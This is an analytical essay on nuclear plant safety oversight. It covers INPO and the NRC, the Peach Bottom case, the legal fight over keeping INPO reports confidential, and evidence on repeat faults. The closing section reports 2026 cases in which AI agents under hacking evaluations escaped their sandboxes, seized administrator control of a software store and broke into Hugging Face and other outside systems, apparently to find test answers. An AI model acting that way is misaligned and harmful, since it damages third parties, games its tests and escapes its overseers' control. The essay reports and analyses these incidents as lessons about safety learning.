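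The letter is less persuasive where Pate objects that the company was adding too many independent reviewers, who would undermine its ordinary managers. He thought the operators had probably behaved worse because they resented the General Electric engineers. That may be true, but without those engineers the NRC might not have heard about the sleeping until much later.

By March 1989 the company had replaced managers from the shift level up to the chief executive, and about half of the new managers came from outside. The NRC let the plant restart that year. The shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* (1989). The NRC had also proposed fining the company $1.25 million and 33 operators $500 to $1,000 each, according to the same newspaper's *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* (1988).

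INPO's share of the credit is hard to judge. The company was already looking for an outsider to run its nuclear business when it forwarded Pate's letter, and it told the NRC that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". The NRC had already reached a similar view of head office. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reports that in September 1987 the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, gave the company's executives what a spokesman called the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard from Zech. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) lists the failure of both plant and corporate management among the reasons for the shutdown.

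INPO's criticism of Peach Bottom seems to have had much more effect once the plant's owner needed the NRC's permission to restart. For more than two years before that, INPO had given the company its worst rating, sent several letters and had its president visit privately, but the company changed too little. INPO understood the problem early, but only the NRC could stop the reactors. The case is good evidence that peer evaluations can find a badly run plant, but it gives little support to the idea that peer pressure alone can fix one.

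### The startups of 2026

Philadelphia Electric was an INPO member, but several companies now developing new kinds of reactor have not joined any INPO programme, and some may not see a reason to.

In April 2026 Camacho reported on nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme that aimed to have new reactors sustaining a chain reaction by 4 July. Only one of them, Natura Resources, was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join as early as 2026. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might take part in INPO's programmes. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without answering the question, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply.

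These answers are weaker evidence of a revolt than they may appear. The supplier programme is for companies that design and sell reactors, and is separate from membership for companies that operate them. Many of the startups are years away from selling electricity. INPO already had 11 reactor vendors in the programme, including newcomers such as TerraPower and X-energy. It had signed non-disclosure agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with another five.

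Of the companies that had not joined, only Aalo gave its reasons. Its adviser Jimmy Glotfelty said that adapting INPO's model to smaller reactors raised questions, and that it was "too early" to commit fully before the company knew how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors. Aalo would use INPO's best practices in the meantime. This is a reasonable position, but a company that uses the practices without joining doesn't get the inspections by outsiders that members do.

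Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, said the startups are trying to make money and will question anything that doesn't contribute directly to their profits. Newcomers have not seen how INPO helps plants run more reliably, so they are more likely to regard it as red tape. Place told the American Nuclear Society that the startups also want to protect their designs, which is why INPO is negotiating non-disclosure agreements.

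Place first replies with the same argument as Rees, that a serious event at any plant, including a newcomer's, would create trouble for the whole industry. He also told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so a company that learns to avoid shutdowns saves money. He accepts that INPO grew up around large conventional reactors, and has invited the newcomers onto a committee that can influence how it adapts. INPO has some experience to offer them, having helped a new type of gas-cooled reactor in China start operating.

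Shared risk is probably a weaker reason for a startup to join INPO than for a utility. A utility with several reactors could lose a great deal from another company's accident. A startup with no operating plant has less to lose, although it does need investors and public acceptance. Established companies therefore have more reason to want startups in INPO than the startups have to join.

INPO will probably gain influence over the startups as they move towards commercial operation. Insurers use its standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Companies that license a plant under the NRC's two older sets of rules will also have to meet the training rule. But the Department of Energy, rather than the NRC, authorises the reactors in the pilot, so a company can start one up before it needs an NRC licence. Place said in January that INPO had not decided what support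 it would give these reactors, and expected to talk further with their owners when they went commercial.

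## Why INPO's reports are confidential, and what that costs

The startups negotiating with INPO want non-disclosure agreements to protect their designs, and INPO's established members get similar protection for their mistakes. Other members can read about a plant's problems, and in many cases the NRC can too, but the public can't, even people who live next to the plant. Lochbaum said he could not cite INPO's event reports because INPO guarded them so closely.

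### The public, the regulator and the name of the plant

INPO does not publish its event reports or plant evaluations. When it gives the NRC a copy of an event report, it marks the copy as proprietary, and the NRC promises to do its best to protect it from disclosure.

The NRC sees much more than the public does. Its staff can read INPO's finished event reports, and they can read a plant's evaluation, but only at the plant. They have no access to the event reports on Nuclear Network, another INPO channel, according to the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2019).

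INPO tells its members which plant had a problem, because its peer pressure depends on naming plants. It shares industry-wide figures fairly freely with outsiders but treats most data that identify a plant as proprietary. Such data can be useful even without the names. Lochbaum describes how researchers at Idaho National Laboratory used ten years of INPO's records to study why emergency diesel generators failed to start, and found that the usual cause was the control circuits.

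### The argument for secrecy

INPO officials gave their reasons to Congress's audit office for GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). Their case depends on three premises:

1. Plants and their workers report candidly only if outsiders cannot use the reports against them.
2. Candid reports produce lessons that other plants would not otherwise get.
3. Those lessons do more for safety than the public scrutiny that secrecy prevents.

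The premise that confidentiality encourages candour is plausible, especially for individual workers. INPO compiles its reports from workers' candid comments, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, a digest of a court case over the reports. A supervisor whose crew skips steps in a procedure would probably say less about it if his words might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. INPO's officials likewise said that companies become defensive when they have to protect their finances and public credibility.

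INPO's members already accept that its confidential reports can hurt them. A poor evaluation can cost a company money through its insurer and embarrass its chief executive. Secrecy also didn't make Philadelphia Electric candid, as the company at first refused to show INPO its investigation of the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom. Federal rules already require plants to describe serious events and their causes in public reports, so secrecy probably helps most with problems that no rule requires a plant to report, such as weak supervision.

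INPO's reports evidently contain lessons that stay useful for decades. When General Electric planned the control room and procedures for a new reactor design, it cited dozens of INPO reports from 1980 to 1991, on events such as dropped fuel assemblies and water draining accidentally from reactors. General Electric's document is public but the INPO reports are not, so an outside reader cannot check whether the designers understood them correctly. Leyse (2019), in *FOIA Request*, asked the NRC to release the reports for this reason. Outside engineers also cannot tell INPO when it has misread an event.

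The third premise is the hardest to test. INPO argued that publication would make companies aim to meet requirements rather than exceed them, and would push INPO into the role of a regulator. But public pressure might also make companies fix more of the problems they admit to, so more candour does not guarantee more safety. In an invented example, plants have 100 problems. If they admit 80 in confidence and fix 60 percent of those, they fix 48. If they admit only 60 in public but fix 90 percent, they fix 54. If publicity raised the share only to 75 percent, they would fix 45, and secrecy would be the better policy.

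The Peach Bottom case gives some support for making INPO's findings public. Leyse quotes a 2007 history of nuclear power by Levy, which says INPO's letter about the plant had a great impact on the company's top officers once it was published. The NRC had already shut the plant down by then, so the letter was not the only pressure on the officers.

In 2008 Leyse suggested that INPO release only old reports that were no longer sensitive and any report that the NRC cites in its own public documents. This seems a reasonable compromise, since releasing a report about a valve that failed in 1981 would discourage few workers from speaking up today.

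### The Critical Mass case

The Critical Mass Energy Project, a public-interest group, asked the NRC for INPO's reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. INPO had given the reports to the NRC voluntarily, on condition that the NRC not release them without INPO's consent. The NRC refused the request, citing the act's Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and commercial or financial information that is "privileged or confidential".

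The courts then had to decide what "confidential" meant. Since 1974 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had used a test from a case called *National Parks*. Commercial information counted as confidential only if releasing it was likely either to make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future or to substantially harm the supplier's competitive position.

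The NRC won in the district court, but in 1987 a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, sent the case back. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nrc*, the panel agreed that INPO did not customarily release the reports, but found too little evidence that disclosure would stop the NRC from getting them. INPO then joined the case. The district court ruled for the NRC again in 1990, reasoning that disclosure would harm the agency's efficiency and its cooperation with INPO. In 1991 the appeals court rejected that reasoning and asked for findings on how disclosure would affect the quality of the reports.

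Those findings would have tested INPO's claim about candour, but the district court never had to make them because the appeals court vacated the 1991 opinion and agreed to rehear the case with all its judges.

On 21 August 1992 the full court ruled that the NRC could keep the reports secret. It held that commercial or financial information given voluntarily to the government is confidential if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. The NRC therefore did not have to prove that disclosure would cause harm. The court kept the *National Parks* test for information that companies must supply. The Department of Justice's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993) records that the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

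The rule has a practical justification, since an agency that cannot promise secrecy may get no information from those who would provide it voluntarily. But the rule is nearly circular, because INPO's reports are legally confidential on the grounds that INPO customarily keeps them confidential. The decision settled whether the NRC may withhold the reports without determining if this makes reactors safer.

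The Supreme Court changed the law in 2019, in a case that began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store took in food stamps. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (Gorsuch, 2019), the Court dropped the requirement of substantial competitive harm because nothing in the wording of the act supported it, and cited the Critical Mass rule as the more traditional reading. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. It did not decide whether the promise is necessary.

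The decision made little difference to INPO's reports, which already met both conditions. It mattered more for information the government requires, because a company can now keep such information confidential without proving that disclosure would substantially harm its business. Ginsburg, who had written the 1987 opinion in the INPO case, dissented in part, along with Stephen Breyer and Sonia Sotomayor, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. By Gorsuch's account, the three would have required proof of at least some harm.

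The NRC answered Leyse's request a few months later. It had asked INPO whether the reports in the NRC's files were still confidential. INPO said they were, and the NRC withheld all of them in full, including at least one from 1981. Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold information but does not itself require it, so the NRC could have pressed INPO to release the older reports.

### What the NRC may read

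The NRC and INPO had an agreement on sharing operating data by June 1981, the date of a memorandum listed in NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*. They have revised it several times. The current agreement dates from December 2022, according to the NRC meeting notice *The annual meeting between the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Institute* (2026). An earlier version, NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007), sets out the terms in detail, though some may have changed since.

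Under the 2007 agreement, INPO tells the NRC in regular calls which events it has judged significant and which reports it is preparing, and later sends the finished reports. It can hold back fragments of unfinished work and information it received in confidence. If such information supports an important conclusion about safety, INPO should try to lift the restriction.

| INPO material | What NRC staff may do | What the public may see |
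|---|---|---|
| Finished event reports | Read them on the NRC's internal network | Nothing |
| Plant evaluations and training accreditation reports | Read them at the plant or, for managers, at INPO's offices in Atlanta | Nothing |
| Event reports on Nuclear Network | Nothing | Nothing |
| Performance data for each plant | Use selected data, after checking them with the plant if a decision about it depends on them | Industry-wide results, and each plant's radiation exposure figures |
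| Monthly data on operation and shutdowns | Use them without restriction | Whatever the NRC publishes |

NRC staff may also watch INPO evaluate a plant, if the owner agrees.

The rule that NRC staff read INPO evaluations without taking a copy probably has a legal purpose. According to the NRC's 2026 inspection manual, when an inspector prints, photocopies or transcribes a company's document, the copy becomes NRC property and subject to the Freedom of Information Act. The courts would probably let the NRC withhold a copy of an INPO evaluation, but nobody can sue the agency for a copy it doesn't have.

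Despite the agreement, a plant must still report to the NRC anything that the NRC's rules make reportable, even if an INPO team discovers it. Federal regulations put that duty on the licensee, and a memorandum that binds neither the NRC nor INPO cannot remove it. The NRC normally publishes these reports, so the public learns the basic facts of a serious event, but not INPO's analysis of the event or its rating of the plant.

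The NRC also leaves most of INPO's findings to INPO. Under the agreement, the NRC pursues correction of a finding only if it involves a significant safety problem and the NRC has no other reasonable way to meet its responsibilities. If a plant discovers a violation because of an INPO evaluation, the NRC treats it like one the plant found by itself. This gives companies a reason to be frank with INPO that does not depend on secrecy.

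### The 1991 review

In 1990 two members of Congress, Peter Kostmayer and Edward Markey, asked GAO whether the NRC was letting INPO do the NRC's job. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

It did find one earlier case in which INPO's work had led to fewer inspections. The NRC had been sending teams of 6 to 10 experienced inspectors to examine how plants were managed, making three visits in fiscal year 1979 and ten in 1981. NRC inspectors who accompanied INPO's teams thought INPO's evaluations were similar but more comprehensive, so in 1982 the agency cut its visits to about three to six a year. It dropped them a few years later for a different reason. Equipment failures and operator errors had disabled the feedwater system at Davis-Besse, even though one of these NRC teams had inspected the plant in the summer of 1984, so the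 agency switched to inspections that examined the hardware in detail.

The more serious problem was with public notices. The NRC was issuing about 90 information notices a year, and over two years it had decided against about 12 more, roughly one in sixteen of those it would otherwise have sent, because INPO had already told the industry. One would have covered a loss of outside power at the Brunswick plant in June 1989, after a maintenance crew put a jumper cable in the wrong place. INPO reported on the event in September. The NRC's staff did not see the need for a notice until December, and they dropped their draft when they learned of INPO's report.

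The plants lost little by this, since they got INPO's warning sooner. The public could still read the plant's own event report, but could not know that the NRC considered the problem relevant to other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent. Under the 2007 agreement, the NRC may not decide against a notice solely because INPO has covered the subject, but it can still take INPO's coverage into account. The NRC issued only six information notices in 2025, and nobody outside the agency and the industry can tell how many others it left to INPO.

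Congress also worried about the opposite risk, that the NRC might not look at INPO's findings. In April 1990 a House subcommittee complained that NRC staff had not reviewed certain INPO reports on the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire before the agency granted the plant a full-power licence. The NRC replied that it did not need to read every report, because licensees had to tell it about significant problems. In August it changed its policy and told its senior inspectors at each plant to read every evaluation promptly and compare it with the NRC's own findings. It also told them not to base regulatory action on the evaluations.

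### Fewer inspections in 2026

The NRC now uses INPO's work to argue for less NRC oversight. The agency's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho in April 2026 that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". At the White House's direction, the NRC is putting fewer resources into oversight and more into licensing. Nieh has defended many of these changes, including a plan to cut inspections at power plants, by arguing that the industry's own safety culture is extremely robust.

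He may be right about the industry, and the NRC has relied on INPO before. In the 2007 agreement, the NRC said it intended to minimise inspections that duplicated INPO's evaluations. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that in training the NRC has "delegated some of its regulatory authority, so to speak" to INPO.

The public cannot check the claim, because much of the best evidence about a plant's safety culture is in INPO's evaluations, which only insiders can read. The NRC publishes most of its inspection reports, so whenever it drops an inspection, the public loses some evidence and depends more on INPO's private judgement.

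Critics made this objection long before the current plan. In a letter to Senator Alfonse D'Amato of New York, now in the NRC's files, a citizens' coalition called Retire Nine Mile One complained that the agency had transferred some of its monitoring to INPO, whose reports were closed to the public. The coalition also objected that INPO did not have to share its findings with the NRC. Inspectors can now read the evaluations, which weakens the second complaint, but the public still can't.

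NRC's *2026 Annual Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)/ U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026) schedules seven hours for the two organisations' executives to meet on 10 August 2026, with one hour open to the public. The NRC could offer better evidence without identifying any plant. If its inspectors still compare INPO's evaluations with their own findings, as the 1990 policy required, the NRC could ask for INPO's agreement to publish how often the two disagreed across the industry, and about what.

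## Evidence on whether the two systems prevent repeat events

The NRC's case for inspecting plants less often depends partly on INPO's methods working. Ho Nieh told Camacho that today's levels of safety and reliability are "possible because of what INPO does". No American reactor has had an accident like Three Mile Island since the industry founded INPO.

American reactors have almost certainly become safer. The Kemeny Commission thought the country should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within its first 400 or so reactor-years. American plants have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another. If the average rate were still one accident per 400 reactor-years, the chance of running for 4,000 without one would be about 1 in 22,000. But plants can improve for many reasons, so a better safety record does not prove that they learned from one another's failures.

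### What would count as success

A warning succeeds if the fault it describes causes less trouble at other plants than it would have without the warning. Suppose 50 plants use the same faulty relay, and each has a 4 percent chance of a failure each year, for an expected total of two failures a year. If half the plants replace the relay because of a notice, the expected total falls to one. To measure the notice's effect, a researcher would need to know which plants had the relay, which replaced it, and how many would have replaced it anyway.

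Serious events are harder to study because they are rare. If a fault causes one event in the fleet every ten years on average, the fleet has a 37 percent chance of having none in the ten years after a notice, even if every plant ignores it.

A fault can also return without causing the same event. The relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open again in June 1985, when the plant lost its feedwater, but this time an operator soon shut the block valve, as the warnings before Three Mile Island should have taught every crew to do.

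### How the NRC tested its own notices

In March 2004, after the Davis-Besse corrosion, the NRC's commissioners told the staff to evaluate whether the agency's notices were effective. The 2005 audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General describes what happened next.

The staff had already listed 104 older notices (36 bulletins and 68 generic letters) and asked experts across the agency to pick the most important. They proposed to check 6 to 10 of these notices at 8 to 10 reactor sites, and the commissioners approved. But the staff could not agree on which notices mattered most, so they checked only two, a generic letter and a regulatory issue summary, which is a type of notice that was not on the list. They visited 12 plants, more than planned, with three in each of the NRC's four regions.

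Based on this, the staff told the commissioners that licensees had responded adequately and that the notices were effective. An NRC statistician told the auditors that even the original plan would have covered too few notices to support such a conclusion. The staff replied that they had intended a case study, not a statistical evaluation. But they had not limited their conclusions to the two notices, as a case study would require.

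The number of plants was also small. If one licensee in ten had failed to act on a notice, a random sample of 12 plants would miss every such licensee more than a quarter of the time. More fundamentally, the staff were checking whether the notices had informed licensees and collected information about what those licensees did, so a notice could pass even if the fault it described kept recurring.

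The auditors thought that preconceptions had influenced the review. Most of the people they interviewed were already satisfied that the programme worked, and one senior executive said his confidence came from many years of using it. He may well have been right, but an experienced official mostly sees the responses that reach him, and without central tracking a missing response could easily go unnoticed. The agency's instructions specified what had to happen before staff closed a notice, but not where to record that it had happened.

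NRC staff generally agreed with the audit's four recommendations. The 2009 directive addressed those on tracking and security advisories, at least formally. It is less clear whether the agency ever acted on the fourth, which was to develop a sound way to measure whether notices work.

### Two warnings that took years to settle

Generic Letter 2004-02 dealt with the strainers that keep debris out of certain pumps in pressurized water reactors. If a large pipe breaks, these pumps eventually have to collect the spilled water from the floor of the containment building and send it back to the core. But the escaping steam and water can tear insulation off nearby pipes, and the insulation can clog the strainers when the core needs the water.

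Engineers knew about this danger long before the letter. In July 1992 insulation clogged the strainers at Barsebäck, a boiling water reactor in Sweden. In 1996 the NRC opened a formal study of the problem in pressurized water reactors. It sent the owners of those reactors the generic letter in September 2004, asking them to analyse their strainers and complete any necessary changes by the end of 2007.

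Most owners installed much larger strainers around that time, but tests suggested that chemicals in the water could make it harder for water to pass through the debris, and that fine fibres could slip through a strainer and collect on the fuel. The NRC closed its general study in July 2019, 27 years after the event at Barsebäck, but it still had to settle some plants' answers to the letter.

The length of the case makes the NRC look worse than it should, because the larger strainers probably removed much of the risk years before the paperwork ended, and the later questions were difficult. But the eight years between opening the study and sending the letter are harder to defend. No American plant has had a large pipe break, so evidence that the new strainers work has to come from tests and calculations rather than operating experience.

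The NRC issued Bulletin 2012-01 after Byron lost one phase of grid power and the loss went undetected. This was a repeat event, because lost phases had gone undetected at other American plants in 2005 and 2007. Those earlier events did less harm, which may be why the NRC did not issue a bulletin then. In May 2013, sixteen months after Byron, a reactor at Forsmark in Sweden lost two phases, and its emergency diesel generators did not start automatically.

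In October 2013, American nuclear executives responded to the bulletin with a voluntary initiative, committing their companies to install equipment that would detect a lost phase and protect the plant from it. In March 2017, the commissioners decided to rely on this initiative and told staff to check that each plant had carried it out before closing the bulletin for that plant. In 2019, the industry revised the initiative to let plants rely on alarms and operators instead of automatic disconnection if a risk analysis supported this.

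Under the initiative, plants made changes that the bulletin could not require, and the NRC did not have to write an order or a rule. But the industry set most of the timetable and could later relax the terms. The revision may have been sensible, because automatic devices can disconnect a healthy supply by mistake. Still, operators at Byron took about eight minutes to work out what was wrong, so a plant that relies on operators needs a clear alarm and good training.

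### Fewer shutdowns and more electricity

There is better evidence on how well plants run in general. *A Dynamic Programming Model of U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Operations* (Rothwell and Rust, 1995) collected figures for the decade after Three Mile Island, and *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) studied 47 older plants in detail.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
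| Unplanned automatic shutdowns per plant per year | 7.4 (1980) | 1.6 (1990) |
| Unplanned starts of safety systems per plant per year | 1.3 (1985) | 0.7 (1990) |
| Output as a share of the maximum possible | 59.8% (1980) | 66.1% (1990) |
| Average time a reactor ran between shutdowns of any kind, at the 47 plants | 26 days (1976–79) | 53 days (1986–91) |

Output kept rising and has been around 90 percent of the maximum for most of this century. Power Magazine attributes the turnaround to a long effort to improve plants' practices and staff.

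Output is a poor measure of safety, however. A plant produces more if it refuels faster or less often. According to Rothwell and Rust, the typical refuelling shutdown grew from about 8 weeks in the mid-1970s to more than 18 weeks in 1982, then shrank to about 13 by 1986–88. Owners also began to refuel every 18 months instead of every 12. Output also falls when a regulator closes plants for good reasons. In 1979 the industry lost about 12 percent of its generating capacity to shutdowns required by the NRC, according to an estimate Rothwell and Rust cite.

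Unplanned shutdowns are a better measure. They usually begin with a malfunction, and the sudden stop stresses equipment and can lead to another failure. David and colleagues therefore estimated the risk that a running reactor would have one. They used 5,349 periods of operation between 1976 and 1991, and adjusted for the time since the last refuelling, the length of the previous shutdown, and whether the plant was in its first year. Their method counts only the time when a plant was running, whereas a plain count of shutdowns would make a plant look better if it was closed for half the year.

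Compared with 1976–79, the average risk was 20 percent lower in 1980–85 and 49 percent lower in 1986–91. The plausible range for the second figure is 44 to 54 percent. The risk fell significantly at 27 of the 47 plants and did not rise significantly at any.

Their counts also give some indication of what improved. Shutdowns that investigators traced to operator error fell by roughly three quarters, from about 1.4 to 0.3 per year of running time, while those from equipment failure fell by about 60 percent. Shutdowns with no identified cause became slightly more common, and some operator errors may have been counted there, but the increase is much too small to explain the fall in operator error. This pattern is consistent with the operator retraining that the accident prompted. The number of training staff grew eightfold between 1979 and 1989, and the number of full-scale control room simulators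 rose from 12 to 71 by 1988.

These figures don't count repeats of known faults separately. A plant that has a new kind of failure every month scores as badly as one that has the same failure every month. The figures also don't reflect hidden damage, such as the cavity at Davis-Besse. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the site's first unit had the lowest estimated risk of an unplanned shutdown of all 47 plants, and its owner also owned the reactor that melted.

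Another reason for caution is that both the NRC and INPO explicitly aimed to reduce sudden shutdowns, so plants may have worked harder on reducing them than on problems nobody was counting.

### Who deserves the credit

The estimates by David and colleagues cannot separate the effects of the two organisations. The NRC introduced its action plan in the year after the accident, and every utility running or building a reactor had joined INPO by the end of 1980, so there was no comparison group of plants subject to only one of them. Their summary refers to efforts "led" by the NRC, but they show only that the risk fell after both sets of changes.

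Most of the fall came after 1985. That timing would fit an effect from INPO, whose training and evaluations needed time to change how people worked. It would also fit an effect from the NRC's requirements, since owners needed years to install the required equipment.

The plants with the highest initial risk improved most, which is what INPO's focus on the weakest performers should produce. But some plants probably had a high rate in 1976–79 because of bad luck, and those would have improved later without any help. At the two Peach Bottom reactors, where INPO's intervention is best documented, the estimated risk fell by amounts too small to distinguish from chance, although the later period includes the years before the company replaced its managers.

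Rothwell and Rust credit stricter NRC rules for the plants' improvement, citing heavier enforcement. The NRC issued about 7 fines per 100 plants in 1979 and about one per plant in 1989, and the average fine more than tripled. The NRC did become tougher as plants improved, but INPO was growing over the same years.

*Uranium Triangle* (2022) compares reactors with one another and finds evidence that regulation matters. Reactors that went through a longer review for their operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events. The paper estimates that a 10 percent longer review is associated with about 4 percent fewer events a month. The result holds with many controls, but a long review may still partly reflect something else, such as a more careful owner. The paper also studies scrutiny before a reactor starts up, so it provides little evidence on whether warnings work afterwards.

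Plants may also have improved by getting older. Owners find and fix early faults, and crews get to know their equipment. David and colleagues allowed for a plant's first year of operation but not for later experience. All 47 plants had started up before 1976, so each was about ten years older in the last period than in the first. Ageing could explain a good part of the improvement. However, some of the apparent effect of ageing may come from the two systems, because a plant's crew learns from other plants' failures as well as its own.

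Another possible cause is the sale of plants to companies that had to compete. After several states opened their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers, which earned money only when their plants ran. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the plants that were sold with changes at the others, and found that safety improved after the sales. Her measures included sudden shutdowns, fires and serious enforcement action by the NRC. A summary published by LSE (2014) describes the estimates as noisy, because such events are rare, but robust to different methods.

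In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods in this line of research and found a much smaller effect on sudden shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. The result is not strong because it depends on those two years, though their criticism covers only one of the measures Hausman used.

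Even if Hausman is right, the sales cannot explain the improvement of the 1980s, since half of them took place in 2001 or later. They also don't help much in judging the NRC or INPO, because sold and unsold plants were subject to both.

The study that comes closest to isolating INPO's effect is a computer model. *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (Khan, 1998), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, modelled how information flows through INPO and connected this to an existing model of a nuclear utility. According to Camacho, the results showed that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

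A model like this can help explain how shared information might improve a plant and where delays would do the most harm. But the benefit it predicts depends on how much the modeller assumes plants learn from INPO, which is the point in dispute. Camacho gives the thesis too much weight by presenting it as evidence that INPO's rigour was effective.

### Known faults that come back

International reports also show that warnings do not always prevent repeat events. *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020) covers all 246 reports that countries submitted for those years to a database of nuclear plant events run by the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Energy Agency. It defines a recurring event as one whose causes and importance for safety are the same as, or similar to, those of an earlier event in the industry. The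 reviewers found such events in the new reports and inferred that plants had not always carried out the earlier lessons effectively.

In 38 of the reports, or about 15 percent, plants had trouble using operating experience or making corrections. Some of the examples show where a lesson got lost:

- Two pressurizer relief valves failed to close in a test because their circuit boards had overheated. Similar overheating had occurred a few years earlier, but the plant had not taken it into account because it happened at a different type of plant.
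- A plant installed a brass valve in a steam system, although an industry notice had described how ammonia in steam attacks copper alloys. The plant apparently ignored the notice because the system had no safety role.
- A reactor shut down automatically after losing outside power. It had done much the same two years before, when the plant blamed an "unknown equipment cause" and made corrections without finding out what had failed.
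- Operators opened a valve at the wrong point and the water level in the reactor rose rapidly. A similar event eight years earlier had given the plant a chance to add a caution to its procedures, and it had not done so.

In the first two cases, someone wrongly judged that the lesson did not apply, as also happened before Three Mile Island. The other two plants failed to learn from their own events, so better information sharing would not have helped them. If the first plant never finds the cause of an event, other plants can't learn from its warning what to fix.

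The 15 percent figure does not measure how often events repeat, because countries choose which events to submit and some of the 38 reports concern corrections that a plant handled badly rather than a known fault that returned. The reviewers found no worsening trend. But such reports cannot show how often warnings worked, because a plant that fixes a fault in time has no event to report.

### Why nobody has counted

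The NRC does not seem to track how many events repeat a fault it has already warned about. *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data* (St. Germain, 2014) lists 15 indicators the agency used to report industry trends to Congress, including sudden shutdowns, safety system failures, radiation doses and coolant leaks, but none of them measures repeat events.

An outside researcher could use public records to start testing whether the two systems prevent repeat events. Idaho National Laboratory keeps a searchable collection of the event reports that plants have sent the NRC since 1980. For each bulletin or information notice, the researcher could count similar events before and after it, and compare plants that had the faulty part with plants that did not. The count would still miss faults too minor to report. Notices also often follow a cluster of events, so the number might have fallen without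 the notice.

INPO has much better data for the purpose. Its equipment database covered more than a million devices in 2014, according to St. Germain, and the laboratory used its failure records to calculate how reliable each kind of component was. But the laboratory may publish only industry averages, and only the NRC and INPO's members can use the version with the underlying data. Outsiders also usually do not know when INPO warned its members about a fault. INPO could compare failures before and after its warnings and publish the totals without naming a plant.

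## The AI containment failures of 2026 as a test case

Nobody has counted how often American reactors repeat a known fault, but in AI we can follow one fault through several companies almost day by day. In 2026, AI models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the computers of outside organisations during tests of their hacking ability, when they should have attacked only simulated targets. The last of the four companies confirmed its case about two months after the first.

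### The order of events

OpenAI's case came out first and was the most serious. In May, agents (AI models that use a computer to carry out tasks) in OpenAI's training runs began leaving one another messages in an internal software store. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed around then. On 27 June a monitoring alert led staff to one of the hacking tests, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the store crashed, and staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI made fixes, reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.

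The next day agents escaped again through a different flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, apparently to find the answers to their test. These dates come from OpenAI's August technical report, in which the company concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review the agents' behaviour. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that their review covered only 7 to 13 July, so the account of May and June comes only from OpenAI.

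| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a test |
| April | The earliest of three more Anthropic cases |
| May | Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own agents, tells Hugging Face, and goes public the next day |
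| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its records, stops all its hacking tests and finds three cases |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies the victims and Irregular, the company that built the tests |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI that its models had a similar case |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its three cases |
| 4 August | OpenAI discloses the Irregular case |
| 5 August | Meta confirms a case |
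| About 10 September | Anthropic's fourth case, the one from January, becomes public |
| 18 September | Google confirms its three intrusions |

### Who told whom

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own role in the breach only after another internal alert on 19 July.

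OpenAI's disclosure then worked much like an NRC information notice. It did not require anyone to act, but Anthropic, a competitor, read it and checked for the same problem. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found three cases in two days. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. Anthropic encouraged other developers to do similar reviews, though again none of them had to.

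The remaining companies got the warning from their supplier Irregular, a security company with offices in Israel and the United States that tests models for several leading developers. Two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also escaped one of its tests and exploited a real website (OpenAI, 2026). Irregular says it informed all the affected developers in late July.

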